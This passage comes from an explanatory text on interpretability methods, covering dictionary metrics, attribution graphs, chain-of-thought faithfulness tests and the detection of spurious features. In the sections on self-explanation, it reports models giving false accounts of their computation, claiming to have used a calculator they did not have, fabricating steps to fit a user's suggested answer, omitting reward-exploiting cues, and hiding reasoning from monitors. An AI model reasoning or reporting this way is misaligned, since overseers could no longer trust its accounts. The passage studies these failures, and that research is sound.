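Loss recovered measures how well the network still predicts text when a researcher replaces the activity with the rebuilt version:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_rebuilt) ÷ (L_ablated − L_original)

Here L is the network's prediction error, and L_ablated is the error after the researcher sets the activity to zero. L_ablated can be very high, which inflates the percentage recovered. If the error is 3 originally, 10 after ablation and 3.35 with the rebuilt activity, the dictionary recovers 95% of the loss. But an increase of 0.35 means the network now typically gives the correct next token only about 70% of the probability it gave before.

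Both measures are also averages, so a rare feature barely affects them, as with output agreement. Suppose the activity has an average variation of 100, and a feature that appears on one token in 10,000 adds 100 whenever it appears. Leaving it out lowers the variance explained by 0.01 percentage points. If its absence raises the error on those tokens by 7, the network becomes about 1,100 times less likely to predict them correctly, but the loss recovered falls by just 0.01 percentage points. Because training penalizes the use of features, the autoencoder gains little from devoting a direction to one so rare.

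### What is in the residual

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of what a dictionary fails to rebuild is predictable. This error therefore matters more than random noise would. A linear function of the original activity could predict about half of the error itself and over 90% of the variation in its size. Larger dictionaries also mostly struggled with the same passages of text as smaller ones.

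The predictable half suggests that the dictionary left out some structure of the kind it was meant to capture. A bigger dictionary might capture more of it. The remainder, which a linear function can't predict, may be fundamentally different. Engels and colleagues tried to reduce it by choosing the features' strengths more carefully each time the network ran, but this made very little difference. Using information from dictionaries in earlier layers helped more.

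The residual also depends on the text used to train the dictionary. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared dictionaries trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for Gemma 2, a language model from Google. The clinical dictionaries left a smaller error, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. The general-purpose ones had missed linear structure that a dictionary could have represented. A dictionary's average score on web text may therefore be a poor measure of how well it covers the network's activity on medical notes.

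None of this shows that the residual contains important features. To find out, a researcher can keep the rebuilt activity, add back parts of the residual and see which behaviour returns. Until someone does that, a statement about the features in a dictionary covers only the part of the activity that the dictionary rebuilt.

### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights. If two training runs on the same network activity produced different features, it would be hard to claim that either set contains the features the network uses.

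*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained dictionaries repeatedly for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Pythia and found that only some features reappeared. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, instability generally decreased in later layers. Training the dictionaries for longer did not remove the instability, but using a different rule for deciding when a feature is active reduced it.

The paper also trained dictionaries on a network with random weights. Very few features reappeared across runs, while trained networks had a large stable group. Stability therefore reflects something the network learned, and a feature that appears in several runs deserves more confidence than one that appears once. But stability doesn't prove that the network uses the feature, because information can be present without affecting the output, as interventions on the one-layer Othello network showed.

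*PhysSAE* (2026) measured the disagreement between dictionaries in networks that solve equations from physics. It trained three dictionaries for each network and paired the directions of any two dictionaries to make their total similarity as high as possible. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity of the paired directions was only about 0.35, or an angle of about 70 degrees. The number may not apply to language models, which are very different from these networks.

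Dictionaries can disagree like this and still account for the same activity. One might describe the points on a map by how far north and east they are, and another by how far north-east and north-west. The second pair of directions is the first rotated by 45 degrees, and either pair can locate every point, so the two dictionaries have identical coverage. But if two researchers each claim that their dictionary contains the network's two basic features, at least one of them is wrong, and both may be.

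### Whether a label is right

A dictionary gives a direction for each feature, but somebody has to look at the text that activates the feature and write a label, often with the help of a language model. The accuracy of the labels has to be scored separately from how well the dictionary rebuilds the network's activity, because a dictionary may rebuild the activity perfectly with every label wrong, or rebuild it poorly and still contain a few features with accurate labels.

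Suppose a feature's 20 strongest activations are all in French text, and a researcher labels it "French". She then checks 10,000 new passages, 500 of them in French. The feature is active in 800 passages, including 480 of the French ones. It is therefore active in 96% of the French passages, but 40% of the passages that activate it are not in French. Those might be Latin legal phrases, perhaps, or English recipes with French names. The 20 strongest examples couldn't have shown this, so she also has to check weak activations and passages where the label predicts that the feature will be inactive.

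That test covers only when the feature is active. A label also suggests what the feature does, so she should strengthen and remove the feature and see what changes. If strengthening it makes the model write about food, "French" was a poor name even if it predicted every activation. Sutter and Yao's group stress in their account of parasite features that evidence about what activates a feature can't replace evidence about what the feature does, or vice versa.

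A convincing label is weak evidence that a feature is sound. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that features which failed to reappear in other runs could still receive plausible explanations. People and language models are good at finding a theme in a few examples, so a better test also scores labels for random directions or for a network with random weights.

### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

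*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes attribution graphs, which combine dictionaries with circuits. Unusually, the graphs show the residual as part of the explanation.

1. Train a kind of feature dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder. Instead of rebuilding activity, it reads the activity before each MLP and predicts what that MLP and later ones will write.
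2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder. The result is the replacement model, whose features people can try to label.
3. For one prompt, add whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and token as an error node. Also keep the attention patterns fixed, so that each head attends where it did in the original model.
4. Calculate how strongly each token, feature and error node affects later features and the output, and draw the strongest connections as a graph.

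The best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts when it ran without corrections. Adding the corrections, called error nodes, guarantees that it matches the original exactly on the prompt being studied, so that match is not evidence of fidelity. The graph does not show where the error nodes come from.

Two scores measure how much passes through these nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens through features. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that comes from tokens and features instead of errors. Nodes that affect the output more get more weight.

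In an example graph, the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. That feature gets 75% of its own input from the tokens and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The completeness score is higher, (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) ÷ 1.8, or about 0.78, because it also counts the explained share of input to partly explained nodes. In a longer chain, the replacement score can fall quickly even if each step is mostly explained.

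Neither score covers the attention patterns, since the method takes them as given. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, the decisive step is that some heads make the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". A graph with fixed attention could show the name moving to the output without showing why the network produced that name.

The graph also describes the replacement model, which may compute the same thing differently from the original. The researchers therefore change groups of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimates that it gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers say that even the successful cases capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The published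 examples are therefore a selection and don't show how well the method would explain a prompt chosen at random.

### Networks built to be sparse

Another approach is to change the network instead of the explanation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so each component has few connections. For a set of simple tasks, circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

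The researchers tested each circuit in two ways. The circuit could do its task without the rest of the network, and removing only the circuit severely damaged performance. GPT-2's name movers failed the second test because the backup heads took over. Passing it is good evidence that no large backup exists for these tasks, though a network could still have smaller backups, or ones that matter on other inputs.

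*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. In the sparse models, including one trained on computer code, a substantial share of the nonzero weights had an understandable role. The share was far lower in ordinary models, where one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each.

A good explanation of a sparse model may not explain the ordinary model it stands in for, which is the one people use. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* tries to connect the two with "bridges", linear maps that convert the activity of an existing model into that of a sparse one and back. The researchers train the sparse model and the bridges together so that text predictions stay good when layers from the two models are mixed. This is stricter than matching the final outputs, because the models have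 to be interchangeable at every layer. But the bridges are themselves learned, so they need the same checks as the maps in causal abstraction, especially on inputs unlike those used to train them.

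## When a language model explains itself

Asking a language model how it reached an answer is much easier than tracing a circuit or training a feature dictionary. But its reply is a separate output, generated one token at a time like any other text. Attention heads can read internal activity from earlier positions, so the reply could draw on what happened when the model chose its answer, though nothing guarantees that it does.

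Training doesn't guarantee that a language model explains itself faithfully. Developers first train the model to predict text that people wrote. That text contains many explanations of how people add numbers or diagnose diseases, but none of how this network does. Developers then usually train the model on human approval, often using a reward model, a second network that predicts which replies people will prefer. The people who rate the replies can't see the network's internal activity, so if two accounts seem equally reasonable and only one is true, they have no reason to prefer the true one. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, report evidence suggesting that reward models make accounts less faithful.

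### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared one such account with the network's internals. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

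The attribution graph for the answer showed two kinds of path running in parallel:

1. An approximate path combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and produced a sum near 92.
2. An exact path used only the last digits. It had in effect memorised that a 6 and a 9 give a total ending in 5.

Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, so the two results together give 95. The model's account is partly true, because the network does use the sum of 6 and 9. But the graph showed no carry, and the account leaves out the estimate of the total.

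Since the graph describes a replacement model, the researchers also intervened in the original one. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. This result would also fit the schoolbook method, because someone who added 9 and 9 by mistake would carry a 1 and get 98 too. Suppressing the approximate features of the two numbers was more informative, because it disrupted the estimate of the total, which the schoolbook method doesn't use, but left the last-digit path intact.

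The last-digit feature also worked in ordinary text. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal, the model had to predict the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

There is good evidence that the model's account at least omits a large part of the method, but some doubt remains. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 plus 6, so the exact digits deserve little weight. The graph also leaves part of the computation unexplained, and that part could include a carry.

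Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition separately from learning to add. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding came from weight adjustments that made its answers more accurate. The schoolbook account is a valid proof that the answer is 95. It would mislead only someone who took it as a record of the model's computation, but such a record is what the model had been asked for.

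### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is more likely to be part of the mechanism that produces the answer than an explanation written afterward, because the model reads its own written steps before it answers. But the answer can also depend directly on the question, and a written step can have a cause that the text doesn't mention.

Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text indicated. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

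In the third example, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer as 4. The network divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine, so the suggested answer produced the step that appeared to support it. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning led to the new one. In the square-root problem, the reasoning led to the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

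These examples show that graphs can sometimes separate real reasoning from invented reasoning. They don't show how common either is, and the researchers started with a clear guess about what they would find. The graphs also couldn't show why the network used the suggested answer, because they hold attention fixed.

### The hint test

A more common test needs no access to the network's internals:

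1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a sentence saying that a professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. Check whether the model's account acknowledges the cue.

The result is usually a rate:

acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose account acknowledges the cue) ÷ (all switched answers)

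Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) traces the approach to Turpin and co-authors, who showed in 2023 that biased prompts could systematically change a model's answers without the bias appearing in its reasoning. Young also reports the main results of Chen and co-authors (2025), who used six kinds of cue with exam-style questions from the MMLU and GPQA collections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

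Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of cue. One cue, which only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, changed few answers. The other five changed answers 10,276 times.

| Cue in the prompt | Switched answers | Accounts that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
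| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| An automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The average acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, with individual models between 39.7% and 89.9%. Models acknowledged cues that involved breaking rules more often than cues that involved social pressure. Young cites a similar contrast from Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

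How often a model mentions a cue depends heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Chen's study, 59% in Chua and Evans's and 74.8% in Young's. Young's cues were more explicit than Chen's, which may have made the model more likely to mention them.

The results also depend on the judge. Young's main judge was a language model that decided whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A second procedure accepted any account that matched certain key phrases and sent only the rest to a panel of models. The average under this second procedure was 82.6%, and the figure for the professor cue was 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under the main judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh under the main judge and first under the second procedure.

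Some switches may also have nothing to do with the cue. Young ran each question once without a cue, and any added sentence can change an answer the model was unsure of. If an irrelevant sentence moved 2% of answers to the suggested option, about 120 of the 650 switches in the 5,976 runs with the "you said this before" cue would be accidental. Accounts that rightly left out the cue in those cases would count as failures.

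Someone who reads only a model's final answer will usually not learn about the cue. A keyword count found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts, but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

### Omitted cues and false reasons

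The hint test does not distinguish an explanation that is true but incomplete from one that is false. Suppose a model has to choose a drug for a patient, and it switches to drug B when the prompt says that a professor prefers B. The model writes that B is safer for people with kidney disease. This explanation is true but incomplete if the professor's preference led the network to produce arguments for B and the kidney argument then determined the choice. It is false if the preference determined the choice by itself and the argument had no effect.

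A false account can also pass the test. If the model writes that the professor prefers B and that a review of the side effects confirms it, the account passes because it mentions the cue, even if the side effects played no part in the answer. The test therefore measures coverage of one planted feature. It is evidence about fidelity only if the account claims, or the reader assumes, that the stated reasons are the only ones.

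Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make this objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the accounts given for switched answers didn't mention the hint. They applied two other tests to those accounts. One replaces the whole account with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. The other test alters the model's weights to make it unlearn a single reasoning step, then checks whether the answer it gives without the account changes. For one of the three models, at least half of the accounts that could be tested this way passed in each task.

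These results show that an account can affect the answer without mentioning the cue. They are weaker evidence that the account is true. In the cosine example, the final answer depended on the invented value of 0.8, so replacing the text might well have changed the answer. The unlearning test is also easy to pass, because only one step in an account needs to have an effect. If each of ten steps had a 7% chance of changing the answer by accident, about 52% of accounts would pass.

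Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 accounts for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k accounts would mention the cue:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of accounts that reached the suggested answer, c is how many of those mentioned the cue, and C gives the number of possible selections. With the professor cue and 16 accounts, one model reached nearly 0.9, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With cues in tags or visual marks, extra accounts made little difference.

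They conclude that many omissions come from compression, since a short text can't include everything. That is plausible for the professor cue, but the score would rise with k for any cue that a model sometimes mentions. If one account in ten mentions the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 will is about 81%. A user usually gets only one account, so it is of limited help that another might have included the real reason.

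Another reply is that the omitted cue may have mattered little. If a model without the cue gives drug A a probability of 51% and drug B 49%, a very weak cue can reverse the choice, and the medical reasons in the account may still have been the main influence on the answer. But if the cue raises B from 5% to 95%, the account has left out the main reason. The usual test counts both cases equally because it records only the answers. Recording the probabilities too would distinguish them.

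Inserted cues are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids them by looking for inconsistencies in a model's answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. At least one answer is false, and the model may have favoured "yes" because of something that neither argument mentions. The paper found such inconsistencies even in models trained to reason at length, although those models generally did better.

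### Changing the facts of the question

In a counterfactual test, researchers change a fact in the question instead of adding a cue, then check whether the model's account correctly indicates which facts matter. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) defines a version of this called causal concept faithfulness. Each concept in a question gets two scores. The first is its true effect on the model's answer, measured by changing the concept. The second is the effect implied by how often the model's accounts cite the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is how well the two sets of scores agree.

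Here is an invented example, in which a language model decides on loan applications.

| Concept | Answers that change when it changes | Accounts that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 40% | 90% |
| Missed payment | 5% | 85% |
| Neighbourhood | 30% | 2% |

The model's explanations are right about debt. They exaggerate the importance of missed payments, which is a failure of fidelity, and leave out the neighbourhood, which is a failure of coverage. A hint test could have revealed only an omission, whereas this test also detects exaggeration. But it covers only the concepts that somebody has listed, so it would miss an influential feature that isn't in the table.

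It also can't detect a false account of the method. Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 correctly implies that both numbers matter. If someone changed 36 to 37, a reader who believed Claude used the schoolbook method would correctly predict its answer of 96.

Researchers can also test whether an account helps people predict what the model will do on new inputs, as Colin and colleagues did with heat maps. In the loan example, someone who believed the accounts would expect a missed payment to matter, although it changes only 5% of decisions, and would fail to predict the 30% that change with the neighbourhood. The addition account would do well on this test, because people using it would correctly predict the model's answer to every sum the model gets right. It would mislead them mainly about the model's mistakes, or about what happens when someone alters the model's internal activity.

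### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that only a small part of a network's activity is readily available for verbal report. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mostly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To find that part, they measured how a small change in the activity at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts:

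J = average of ∂h_final ÷ ∂h

Here h is the activity at the chosen layer, h_final is the activity at the last layer, and J is a table of the average effects. Combining J with the network's last step, which turns activity into token scores, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. For example, strengthening the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely to write "soccer" at some point, though not necessarily next.

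In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the "soccer" direction was strong, and the model named soccer. When they replaced that direction with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby.

This follows partly from the method, which picks directions for their effect on words. The researchers therefore split the model's full representation of each concept into a part made of these directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then used each part, at equal strength, to swap one concept for another.

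| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the model's top five words |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% |
| The reportable part of the concept | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% |

Also stopping the rest of the concept from activating the word directions in later layers reduced its effect to zero. So a concept can be strongly present in the network and still have almost no effect on what the model reports.

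In another experiment, researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, it produced "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" didn't appear among the strongest directions. When they asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" did appear, and the model answered correctly. The network had used the grammatical property in both cases, but the property's name became available only when the question required it. Asking a model to explain itself afterwards may therefore produce the activity that its explanation describes.

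A model can also report a thought that nobody implanted. In one experiment, researchers told a model that they might have implanted a thought, then wrote the start of its reply, in which it claimed to have detected one. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", although they had implanted nothing. The direction for "elephant" was already strong while the model read the prompt. When the researchers injected the direction for "lightning", the model reported lightning.

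These reports did reflect something in the network, but the experiments tested only whether the model could name an active concept, which is easier than explaining how that concept affected an answer. The method finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, so the model may still be able to report a concept that the readings miss.

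### When accounts become more informative

A reader should learn more about how a model reached its answer from its written reasoning when the model can't do the task without it. A network has a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so for a long calculation it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back. Young cites work by Lanham and co-authors, who shortened Claude models' written reasoning or added mistakes to it. The effect on the answers varied greatly from task to task.

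Even necessary steps may not explain why the model took them, as the cosine example shows. They may also not mean what they appear to mean. Young cites Roger and Greenblatt, who showed that language models can hide reasoning in text that seems to be about something else. Baker and co-authors, whom Young also cites, argue that a chain of thought can still help detect bad behaviour even if it doesn't match the computation perfectly. But it can become less useful as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than its predecessor's.

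Training affects how often models acknowledge cues. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. The extra room in longer texts can't fully explain this difference, since Chen and co-authors found that accounts that left out the cue were longer than those that mentioned it. They also found that rewarding correct answers increased acknowledgement only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training taught models to exploit cues for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

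Developers could instead train a model to explain itself better. Zaman and Srivastava worry that this would teach it to mention hints whether or not they affected its answer. A model could score 100% on the hint test by acknowledging every hint in the prompt. To detect this, researchers would also have to count how often it attributes its answer to a hint when removing that hint leaves the answer unchanged.

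Training can also make an explanation true by changing the mechanism it describes. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and representations of words such as "honest" became active inside the network. Removing those representations largely reversed the improvement. If a developer similarly trained a loan model to say that it ignores neighbourhoods, the model might start to ignore them, or it might only learn to say so. Changing the neighbourhood in an application and checking whether the decision changes would show which had happened.

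## Finding a feature that nobody has named

A researcher changes the neighbourhood on a loan application to test a model only if she already suspects that neighbourhoods matter. Finding a feature that nobody suspects is harder, because the search also has to identify which feature to test.

Most explanation methods can only check for features that somebody has already identified. A concept score needs example pictures of the concept, and a surrogate can use only recorded features. The hint test checks for a cue that the researcher inserted, and causal abstraction starts from an algorithm that the researcher wrote. Heat maps don't need the feature to be named in advance, and they helped to show what was wrong with the COVID-19 networks. But they work only if the image contains the feature and the viewer realises that the marked region is a problem.

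### Planted tags, stripes and blur

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a spurious signal that the user doesn't know about. In its motivating example, which resembles the invented X-ray classifier, an engineer receives a network that detects knee arthritis from a hospital tag, and she doesn't know that it uses the tag.

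They worked with X-rays of hands (to classify bone age), X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment they planted one signal in the training images of a single class. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes:

spurious score = (images that switch to the signal's class) ÷ (images tested)

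They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

For heat maps, they defined three measures, each of which is the similarity between two maps. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

- Known-signal detection compares the spurious network's map of an image that contains the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
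- Cause for concern compares the spurious and normal networks' maps of images without the signal. A high value means that someone with only ordinary images gets no warning.
- False alarm compares the two networks' maps of images that contain the signal. A high value means that a map can look incriminating even when the network ignores the signal.

These are the results for bone age.

| Attribution method | Known signal (tag) | Cause for concern (tag) | False alarm (tag) | Known signal (blur) |
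|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but they hardly marked the blur. They also marked the tag when the network didn't use it. For dog breeds, the normal network's gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal tag map, compared with 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag. A highlighted tag therefore doesn't prove that the network uses it, but it is a reason to run an intervention.

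Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no reliable warning when the user has only ordinary images. This can be true even for the three of the four methods whose maps looked quite different between the two networks (values of 0.35 to 0.39 in the table), because the engineer has only one network. She can't see how a normal network's map would look, and a difference between the maps wouldn't tell her that the cause was a tag.

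Concept scores were better at confirming a suspected feature. When the researchers included the tag or the stripes among the concepts, the scores distinguished spurious networks from normal ones and raised fewer false alarms than heat maps. The scores did not distinguish the networks for blur. When the researchers used only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, the scores did not differ significantly between the networks for any of the signals.

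They also tried ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and treats the segments as concepts, so nobody has to supply a list. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The last method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For an image with a planted signal, more of the top-ranked images also had that signal if the network relied on it than if it didn't. A user would have to choose such an image and then notice what the top-ranked images had in common.

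### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told only some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for deployment. The table gives the median ratings.

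| What participants saw | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The spurious model's median rating fell below the midpoint only among participants who knew about the signals and saw concept scores. No explanation led participants who didn't know about the signals to reject the model conclusively.

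The explanations did have some effect. Uninformed participants who saw heat maps or concept scores gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 and the normal one a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The difference suggests that some participants sensed a problem, but medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and a hospital would need stronger evidence to reject a classifier.

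### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain the information even if people can't find it. They also criticised the similarity measures. In their test with artificial heat maps, perfect maps scored 1.000 for known-signal detection and pure noise scored 0.965.

Their alternative replaces the human reader with a second classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations of the remaining 60 networks. From each explanation alone, the classifier predicted whether the network was spurious or normal. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

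| Planted signal | Heat maps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |

On a second collection, containing three-dimensional shapes, accuracy from heat maps was at least 0.987 for all three signals. With the planted square, the classifier was right every time, even for images that had no square and came from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in such maps that a person could have used.

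The two papers' findings are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues showed that uninformed people can't reliably detect a spurious network from its explanations, and Cardozo and colleagues showed that the explanations can still carry enough information to detect one. But their classifier was trained on 140 labelled networks, half of which relied on the same signal used in the test. The engineer doesn't know the signal, so couldn't build that training set. The reported scores also don't show whether a classifier trained on squares would recognise a network that relies on a hospital tag.

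Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if spurious networks were rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 networks are spurious and the detector correctly classifies 80% of each kind. It would flag 40 spurious networks and 190 normal ones, so only 17% of its warnings would be correct. Combining many explanations of the same network could raise that share.

Cardozo's classifier worked by comparison, but a person looking at a single heat map has nothing to compare it with. Several methods provide a comparison without requiring anyone to guess the feature first.

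### Comparing one model with another

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep neural network with a classifier that used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses with excellent accuracy. On some horse pictures, though, the neural network's heat map marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked the lower left corner.

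The corner contained a source tag, a small watermark that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the neural network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

Researchers can also compare a language model with an earlier version of itself. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Minder and co-authors had one language model compare another's internal activity before and after extra training. The first model inferred what that training was about much more accurately than methods that only questioned the second.

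Comparing two networks reveals only the features they use differently. If both horse classifiers had used the tag, their heat maps would have agreed. The COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained would also make poor references for one another, because they all learned from the same mismatched collections. A network trained on data from another source is a better reference.

### Grouping the heat maps of a whole dataset

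People rarely look at thousands of heat maps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to summarise them, called spectral relevance analysis:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of one class.
2. Group similar maps by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from their similarities. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests that the groups are distinct.
3. Look at examples from each group and decide whether the classifier's apparent strategy makes sense.

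For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, this produced four groups. One was based on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

The aeroplane pictures are a better test of the grouping, because the researchers had already found the watermark by looking at individual maps. They had inspected the neural network's maps for all 20 classes by hand and noticed nothing wrong with aeroplanes. Grouping the maps then showed that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that software adds to the edges of pictures to make them square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

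An intervention confirmed this discovery, but the method can find only features that the heat maps mark. Adebayo's maps barely marked the blurred background, so grouping thousands of such maps would probably not have revealed it. A very rare feature may also produce a group too small for anyone to examine.

### Looking at what the explanation gets wrong

An explanation's residual can also point to a missing feature. The table shows the errors left after predicting the X-ray classifier's score from the lesion alone.

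| Lesion | Tag | Actual score | Predicted score | Error | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.85 | +0.15 | 47.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 47.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.15 | +2.85 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.85 | −2.85 | 2.5% |

Suppose a researcher sorts 10,000 images by error. The 250 images with the largest positive errors all have a tag, and none of the 250 with the largest negative errors do. She can discover the tag by comparing the two groups, even if she didn't suspect it beforehand. In a real network, the errors would come from many missing features at once, so the groups would differ much less clearly.

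There is little direct evidence of how well this works. The nearest tested case is ELUDE, where one of the unnamed directions in the remainder turned out to correspond to castle-like buildings. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes feature dictionaries trained on photographs that included no tench, a kind of fish. It suggests that if a dictionary represents one concept worse than the others, that concept may be new. But measuring how well a dictionary represents tench requires labelled pictures of tench, so the researcher would already know the concept even if it was new to the dictionary.

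### Searching a feature dictionary

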